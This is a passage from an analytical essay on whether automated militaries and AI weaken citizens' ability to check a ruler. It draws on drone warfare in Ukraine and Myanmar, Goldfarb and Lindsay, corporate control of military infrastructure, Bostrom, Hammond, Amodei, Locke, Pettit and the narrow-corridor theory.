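Both sides keep developing countermeasures. Some pilots avoid jamming by flying drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. Troops hang nets over supply roads and carry shotguns. Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, while a Patriot missile used to shoot one down costs about $4 million, so Ukraine began building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars. Smith expects fast-firing guns and then lasers to make each shot cheaper still. The radar, vehicles and power supply these weapons need would still be expensive, and governments can afford them more easily than rebels can.

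Ukraine shows that a smaller state can hold off a larger one, with help from rich allies and a drone industry that, by its own account, built about two million aircraft in 2024. Its experience is weaker evidence about whether citizens could hold off their own government.

### Drones among Myanmar's rebels

Myanmar is a closer test. After the army seized power in February 2021, its opponents, none of whom could have afforded a conventional air force, turned shop-bought quadcopters and crop-spraying drones into bombers for a few hundred to several thousand dollars each. In October 2023, three ethnic armed groups used drones heavily in an offensive that overran scores of army posts in the north. In April 2024, other opponents attacked the capital, Naypyidaw, with about thirty drones, which seem to have done little damage.

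The army then bought jammers and large numbers of drones of its own, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. It is hard to say how much of this recovery came from the new equipment, because the army had also begun conscription and kept up its air strikes. China, the source of many of the rebels' drones and parts, had tightened its export controls in 2023 and pressed ethnic armies near its border to stop fighting. Orwell's rule held in Myanmar for two or three years, until the richer side bought drones and some defenses against them.

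The weaker side in a war is also not the same as the common people. In August 2024, drones killed many Rohingya civilians, a persecuted Muslim minority, as they tried to flee western Myanmar. Survivors blamed the Arakan Army, one of the groups that had joined the 2023 offensive, but the Arakan Army denied responsibility. When more groups can kill from the air, civilians may face more threats.

Cheap drones would do little to help the fifty thousand people in the square. A few dozen might disable some vehicles or injure the president, but they would not stop four hundred machines in one night. An armed attack would also give any wavering soldiers a reason to fire. Drones would be more useful in a rebellion that lasted for years, if the rebels could keep buying parts.

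### Why better prediction may need more people

The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology, think AI will make people more important in war. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) applies the economic idea that when one good gets cheaper, people want more of the goods that go with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

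Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as the chance that a lorry is carrying weapons. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many to justify stopping that lorry. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so an army will make far more predictions, and somebody has to judge what to do about each one. How well a machine can take over a decision depends on the data and on how difficult the judgment is.

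| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines do well, as in logistics | Machines are risky, as when they pick the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect poor data and difficult judgments to be most common in combat. A clever enemy will make both worse by trying to present a machine with problems it wasn't trained on. Even junior soldiers would then have to check where a prediction came from, adapt it to local politics and repair the software. If so, an automated army would still contain many people who make decisions, and a ruler would still need their cooperation.

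Goldfarb and Lindsay also note an important exception. If a commander can specify in advance exactly when to act, one judgment can cover a huge number of cases, and an organisation has a reason to concentrate its decisions at the top. They thought war rarely allowed this, but an order to shoot anyone still in the square at nine o'clock comes very close to meeting the condition. The government owns the cameras, the place doesn't move, and the crowd is not an army that can change its tactics. The order is monstrous, but a commander who doesn't care about the people in the square won't find the judgment difficult.

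### The institutions behind automation

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) extends the argument from individual decisions to whole institutions. Lindsay argues that commercial AI works well because businesses have shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and steady streams of similar transactions. A company can collect millions of past examples and agree on what counts as success. Wars, by contrast, are rare and confusing, and the people fighting them disagree about their aims.

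His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he believed that nobody could make its software trustworthy. Programmers could not know what decoys the enemy would use, and they could not test the system in a real attack. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. During the Vietnam War, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

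Lindsay concludes that an army which depends on AI will depend more on people, because somebody has to keep negotiating access to data, fixing systems and revising goals. These people overlap with the technicians who could ground a ruler's machines by stopping work. But he accepts that automation should work best where institutions are strongest and the regime agrees on what it wants. Although he is sceptical about robot armies, he expects AI to help with censorship, surveillance and internal security, which he calls "great news for authoritarians and bad news for civil society".

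### What AI agents change

Some of this reasoning depended on the AI available at the time. In 2023 Lindsay wrote that all the AI then attracting attention was automated prediction, and that artificial general intelligence was science fiction. By 2026 armies were planning to use AI agents, which combine a language model with tools and a memory to plan a task, act, check the result and try again.

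In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives the example of a commander who decides mid-operation to look for a hostage. An older system could look only for things programmers had anticipated, but the commander can tell an AI agent in ordinary language that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. The agent might then detect a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes in images from three cameras and identify the most likely truck. It can send another sensor to look again without human approval. If ordered to keep control of the air over a sector, it can divide that order into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar.

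| Premise of the sceptics | Did it depend on the AI of 2020–23? | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| AI only makes predictions | Yes | Agents also plan, choose tools and act |
| People must define goals precisely beforehand | Yes | A commander can give a goal in ordinary language |
| Data in war are poor and enemies adapt | Only partly | Agents can look for more data, but an enemy can still deceive them |
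| Somebody must decide what is worth killing for | No | Nothing, though one person can decide it alone |

AI agents weaken the argument most in the middle of an organisation, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expected analysts and junior officers to interpret orders and reconcile conflicting reports. Davidovic thinks agents will take over those jobs, and she objects because nobody could then exercise real judgment over that part of an attack. Handing those jobs to agents would also reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade, because he could decide the aims himself and leave software to interpret them.

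Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using language models. Anduril sells Lattice, a system that combines feeds from thousands of sensors, but she found no public evidence that a language model runs it. American intentions are clearer. The Pentagon promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its AI strategy of January 2026, and soon afterwards its Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language.

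The Iran war gives some support to both sides. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble the aircraft and weapons for each strike. These uses go well beyond logistics, the safest use in Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme. But *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* (The Conversation) gives Lindsay's reply that the campaign's speed depended on decades of investment, extensive infrastructure and skilled staff. The best evidence would be the number of people involved in each strike compared with earlier air wars, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

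Having many people in an organisation also helps only if they use their judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public in a hypothetical target-identification exercise, where advice came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training seemed to make them more likely to use the AI appropriately, though the experiment could not prove that training was the cause. An army can probably teach officers to question its software, but a ruler who wants obedience has no reason to do so.

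### Companies as holders of military power

Some writers think power over war is moving from governments to companies. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) writes that AI depends on data, computing power, connections, energy and skilled workers. A few American companies dominate most of these. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the global cloud infrastructure market. Australia had 0.88% of the world's computing capacity in late 2022, and it is paying Amazon to build the cloud that will store its top-secret intelligence. She argues that such companies can affect even a smaller state's decision to go to war by threatening to withdraw a service, shaping policy and public opinion, or tempting it with help.

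*Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"* (Barrett-Taylor and Ford, 2025) describes how defence ministries come to depend on private companies. A ministry used to own the tanks it bought, but it may now subscribe to a command system whose software, AI model and servers belong to three different companies. Any of them can stop the system by ending a licence or withholding an update, and an outage at any of them can stop it too. Barrett-Taylor and Ford cite the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence, and argue that a state that rents its means of violence holds that monopoly only on its suppliers' terms.

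The best-documented case concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's forces relied on it from the start of the Russian invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and Ukrainian officials urgently asked SpaceX to switch it on. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had cut off existing coverage during the attack, then corrected himself.

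An unelected businessman thus blocked a military operation by a government fighting for its survival. He mostly delayed rather than prevented such attacks, since Ukrainian sea drones damaged at least one Russian warship at Sevastopol on 29 October. SpaceX later signed a contract with the Pentagon to supply Starlink to Ukraine, which Hammond-Errey calls a more traditional arrangement.

Dependence on a private supplier can also give power to the supplier's government, which weakens the claim that companies are displacing states. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government had been paying for, and Maxar, the company that took many of them, complied. Two months later, according to Hammond-Errey, Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions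 on him, although Microsoft has denied cutting off the court. Small states have lost some control over their own armed forces, but part of that control has gone to the US government rather than to companies.

The companies have less leverage over Washington. Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue that a government can't dismiss a platform as it would a mercenary, because the same infrastructure supports everything from tax collection to war. Their argument is fair for cloud services and satellites, which the owner can switch off, but less so for an AI model the customer already holds, as the evidence in the Anthropic dispute showed.

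Suppose a president wanted to use drones to clear protesters from a square, and the drones relied on a foreign company's satellites. He would also need the cooperation of the company's chief executive, who might be the only person involved beyond the reach of his police. But to stop him, the company would have to notice what was happening and decide to act within a few hours, and it might prefer to keep the contract. The president could also avoid the risk by buying drones that work without a connection.

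## Is a stronger, automated state worth the danger?

A more powerful state may be worth having if people other than its ruler can stop it. Hobbes wanted a sovereign who could keep out foreign enemies and stop people at home from killing each other. A government would fail at those tasks if its rivals had better machines, or if it could not stop a private citizen from using a catastrophic technology. These are serious arguments for a stronger state, but they support detection and defence much more strongly than they support letting one person command a machine army.

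### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a careful case for much stronger policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

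His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Governments could close every physics department and confiscate glass, but the secret would still get out, and somebody would destroy a city for money, for revenge or out of curiosity.

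Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have very varied motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

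Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The police would therefore have to catch them beforehand. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitoring the feed for suspicious activity. When the software finds some, an officer watches the video, questions the wearer and may send police or a drone. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

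He acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. Building it and leaving it switched off would still create "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on. But he doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests a design that works only if several independent parties give permission, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

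Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports less than a ruler might claim. Bostrom wants states to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and a demonstration against a cancelled election is not one of them. False alarms are also a reason not to let the machines act alone. Suppose the software flags 99% of the 8,000 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It would flag about 7,900 real plotters and eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. A drone that fired on every alert would carry out a massacre, so the scheme needs the officer who asks questions first.

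Nobody knows how close a black ball is. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money, yet its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. AI could reduce the skill needed for such an attack. Amodei, who knows these models well but also sells them as chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a later post that the company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most advanced models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

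Bostrom's second gap, between states, is harder to close by policing. He describes a technology that rewards whoever attacks first, possibly swarms of killer drones. Better surveillance at home would not solve that problem and might worsen it, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. He thinks the remedy is strong global governance. Under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could provide it, with or without anyone's consent.

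### Hammond on the risk of a weak state

The economist Samuel Hammond worries as much about governments collapsing as about them becoming tyrannical. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines everyone suddenly owning cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, line their walls with lead, or set up a powerful authority to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI is already much like the glasses, because it can extract information from signals that used to be meaningless, such as the way Wi-Fi waves bounce around a room.

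Hammond reads Hobbes's case for the sovereign as an argument about negative externalities, the costs that people impose on others. The more harm technology lets individuals do to each other, the more likely a country is to end up with civil conflict or harsh enforcement. A few people's actions can lead to restrictions on everyone, as the 19 hijackers' did for air travel after September 2001, and Hammond fears that ordinary places will start to operate like airports. He also expects liberal governments to lose power relative to the rest of society, because AI spreads faster in private hands and constitutional rights restrict the government's use of it more than a company's. This leaves liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between an AI Leviathan, which would restore order through Chinese-style surveillance, and the collapse of the state.

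His historical model is the printing press, which he believes helped cause the English Civil War by spreading dissent faster than the authorities could contain it. The comparison is suggestive, but the Dutch Republic had a freer press and got through the 1640s without a civil war. Hammond's account of 2001 also shows how a frightened government can do harm. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra deaths on American roads in the following year. He also notes that the new security measures outlasted the panic and that officials used some of them against domestic threats.

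To avoid the AI Leviathan, Hammond wants liberal governments to adopt AI themselves, give up the functions it makes obsolete, and speed up defensive technology so that people have less reason to demand total surveillance.

### The argument from deterrence

The other main argument for automation is the threat from rival states. If armies run by AI can defeat any other kind, and at least one dictatorship is building such an army, a democracy that refuses to build one may lose its independence. Its citizens would then be subject to a foreign ruler's automated army, and the limits they had placed on their own government would no longer protect them.

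Amodei makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He imagines AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and compares a war between a state with this AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, because AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also fears that a lead could become permanent, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and concludes that democracies must match and outclass their autocratic rivals.

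*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei asks the wrong question, because other countries should care whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. A government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else, and Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The distinction is sound, but it does little to reassure Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A government's intentions can also change before its neighbours have time to build an army.

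A more serious difficulty is that officials in Beijing can use the deterrence argument too. Kritski and Almeida observe in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026) that Washington and Beijing each believe restraint would give the other an advantage. Both might prefer that neither had a machine army, but each builds one for fear that only the other will have one. If they end up evenly matched, neither is safer from the other, and both populations live beside a force that their rulers could turn on them. Amodei himself sees this danger and compares it to the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where rival powers cannot defeat each other but each represses its own people. Kritski and Almeida hope that fear of disaster will push the rivals towards common rules, as it did with biological weapons in 1972.

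Deterrence also depends on what the weapons can do to an invader, so it does not require letting a president send them into his own capital without anyone else's approval.

### Locke's lions and the kindly master

John Locke, in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), agreed with Hobbes that people without a government lack a judge to settle their disputes. But he pointed out that people under an absolute ruler have no judge to settle their disputes with the ruler, so submitting to one does not solve the problem. He wrote that to believe otherwise is to think people so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes, "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

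Elsewhere in the book, Locke argued that someone at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. The separate men have different aims and get in each other's way, while the commander has 100,000 times the force of any one of them and no better character. Locke's commander still needed his men to be willing to follow him, but a commander of machines would not need anyone's willingness.

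Automation also weakens Locke's remedy. He held that after a long series of abuses the people may resist their ruler by force, and he thought rulers who knew this would behave better. But the threat of resistance restrains rulers only if the people have some chance of winning, and the fifty thousand in the square would have almost none against automated forces.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the president's subjects would not be free even if he were a decent man who would never give the order. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he has to keep the master in a good mood, and he knows that the kindness could end tomorrow. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under someone who can interfere in your life as he pleases, whether or not he does. People who lived near the president's machines would have a reason to flatter him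 and to stay away from public squares. Pettit thinks a state can rule without dominating its citizens if they share control of it and can effectively contest what it does.

The political theorists Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They think the mere possibility of a whipping takes away little of the slave's freedom if the master will almost certainly never use the whip. This disagreement matters less for an automated army than for a single kind master, because the army will pass to the president's successors, and nobody can say how likely it is that all of them will be kind.

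In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American international relations scholar Daniel Deudney draws on republican ideas to argue that people are unsafe both in anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under a hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. As weapons become able to destroy over greater distances, people need common institutions that cover a wider area, but those institutions should bind all the members without putting a ruler over them. Deudney could therefore accept Bostrom's warning and still reject a dominant superpower as the solution. One of his examples is the early United States, whose states joined together for safety but kept their own militias. That union ended in civil war in 1861, the kind of outcome Hobbes would have predicted.

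### The Hobbesian reply and the evidence on deaths

The English Civil War strengthens the Hobbesian reply. In March 1642 Parliament claimed command of the militia without the king's consent, the king called out troops on his own authority, and by August they were at war. If a legislature and a president each controlled half of a machine army, or each held a key and disputed when the other could use it, they might repeat that quarrel with much better weapons. Locke may be right that an absolute ruler is more dangerous to his subjects than they are to each other, but a Hobbesian would answer that the real alternative to one such ruler is two equally dangerous powers fighting over the same country.

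Counts of past deaths should help decide who is right. The estimates of total deaths below come from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, from research on Cambodia, and from surveys by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation. The annual rates are rough calculations from those totals.

| Case | Estimated deaths | Share of the population dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| Killings by governments worldwide, 1900–1987, excluding battle deaths | 169 million | About 0.07% |
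| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | 1.5 to 2 million | 5 to 7% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo during and after its wars, 1998–2007 | 5.4 million | About 1% |

If these figures are even roughly right, an average year under a government was far safer than a year in Congo, where the state had largely collapsed. But Cambodia's government killed its people at several times the rate at which people died in Congo. The figures therefore offer evidence to both Hobbesians, who can cite the average, and Lockeans, who can cite the worst case.

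All the figures are disputable. Many scholars think some of Rummel's totals are too high. Most of the Congolese victims died of disease and hunger, and critics who assume that more of them would have died anyway estimate a much lower toll. The categories also overlap. Neighbouring governments sent armies into Congo, so too little government was not the only cause of the deaths there. The Khmer Rouge took power by winning a civil war.

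The harm done by a civil war or a tyranny depends on how long it lasts as well as how fast it kills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civil war kills 1% of the population each year for ten years, while a tyranny kills 0.2% a year. The tyranny kills more people in total only if it lasts more than 50 years. Past tyrannies ended when soldiers deserted them, successors reformed them or foreign armies invaded, as Vietnam's did in Cambodia. An automated state would have no soldiers to desert it, so it may last longer than past tyrannies suggest.

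History cannot settle the main question, because every past government depended on large numbers of armed people, and no private citizen has ever had a weapon like Bostrom's easy bomb. Death counts also cannot resolve Pettit's objection to unchecked power, which applies even where nobody dies. Rummel found that democracies killed far fewer of their own citizens than dictatorships did. Many democracies have been strong states, so strength alone does not seem to make a state kill its citizens. However, democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful, which may explain part of the difference.

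### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turn that pattern into a theory in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They plot the power of the state against the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and hold officials to account. They call a state that is much stronger than society a Despotic Leviathan, and one that barely functions an Absent Leviathan, which leaves people at the mercy of warlords or clans. Liberty exists only in a strip between the two, where a Shackled Leviathan is strong enough to protect people and they are strong enough to control it. The state and society must both keep growing stronger to stay there. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

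*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to plot countries on this graph over time. Britain and the United States end inside the corridor, China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo stays weak on both measures. The results match the book but support it only modestly, since a language model has probably learned the book's classifications. The study also places Mobutu's regime before Congo's independence in 1960, although he did not take full power until 1965.

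Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They mean systems that match the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. A government could use them to watch every camera continuously and punish every minor offence. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers usually get away with this, but software makes each case visible. Citizens and criminals, meanwhile, could use AI to disguise their finances and invent false identities until officials could no longer tell what was going on.

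Bullock and colleagues also cite Van Noort's research on why industrial jobs helped democracy. Large manufacturing workforces could mobilise more easily and were harder for rulers to suppress. AI could reverse both effects by replacing the workers and making suppression easy. The change could come through a series of reasonable decisions. If an AI system does an official's job better and for less money, good administration seems to require replacing the official, but each replacement removes a person who might have refused an improper order. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight inside partly automated agencies, privacy technology and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

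The corridor theory is a better guide to the problem than either Hobbes or Locke alone because it treats a weak state and an unchecked one as equally real dangers, but it is less helpful about what to do. Society cannot match a machine army by buying its own drones, so it would have to grow stronger in other ways, such as through courts that can obtain targeting logs and legislatures that can lock the weapons. These institutions take years to build, while a government with enough money can order machines at once. The theory also gives no measure of the corridor's width, so a country might leave it without noticing.

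Hammond uses Switzerland as his model of a country inside the corridor and contrasts it with Afghanistan. He credits its federal structure, which leaves its 26 cantons a good deal of autonomy. Switzerland also conscripts its citizens into a part-time army, and in 2013 about 73% of voters chose to keep conscription. The Swiss state is strong partly because its army is made up of the people it governs, and automation would remove that feature first.

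### Amodei's limits

Amodei writes that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own citizens. He treats autonomous weapons as a harder case, because they have helped to defend Ukraine and might help to defend Taiwan. His main fear about them is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive, new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, and an international taboo on the worst uses.

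Like the limits in Anthropic's contract, the two absolute bans would not stop the president from clearing the square. Only Amodei's proposal about fingers on the button addresses that, and it is vague. His general test is also hard to apply to weapons. A drone army that needs few people is fast and cheap, which makes it useful against an autocracy but also makes a democracy that owns one more like its adversary.

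Amodei admits that AI tools need so few operators that a government might bypass its usual safeguards, and that some democracies are already losing those safeguards. This exposes the main weakness of his plan, that its limits depend on the government they are supposed to bind. A president's appointees would enforce the surveillance ban and his lawyers would interpret it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that some critics pointed to Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The company's dispute with the Pentagon a few weeks later suggests that Amodei was sincere, but this did not constrain the government.

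English history after 1689 is good evidence against Hobbes, who would have said that trying to limit the sovereign is hopeless because whoever can enforce the limit is the real sovereign. The Bill of Rights of that year barred the king from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament also controlled his money. Lenders trusted a government that Parliament supervised, so it could borrow more cheaply, and over the next century Britain became one of the strongest military powers in Europe.

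Parliament controlled the army partly because soldiers can desert or mutiny. It usually passed the Mutiny Act, which allowed courts martial to punish both offences, for only a year at a time. A king who let the Act lapse would have had trouble keeping his regiments together. Machines do not desert, so a president would not need a yearly law to keep them in service. A modern legislature would have to make the president depend on it deliberately, for example by requiring weapons that stop working unless it renews their codes.
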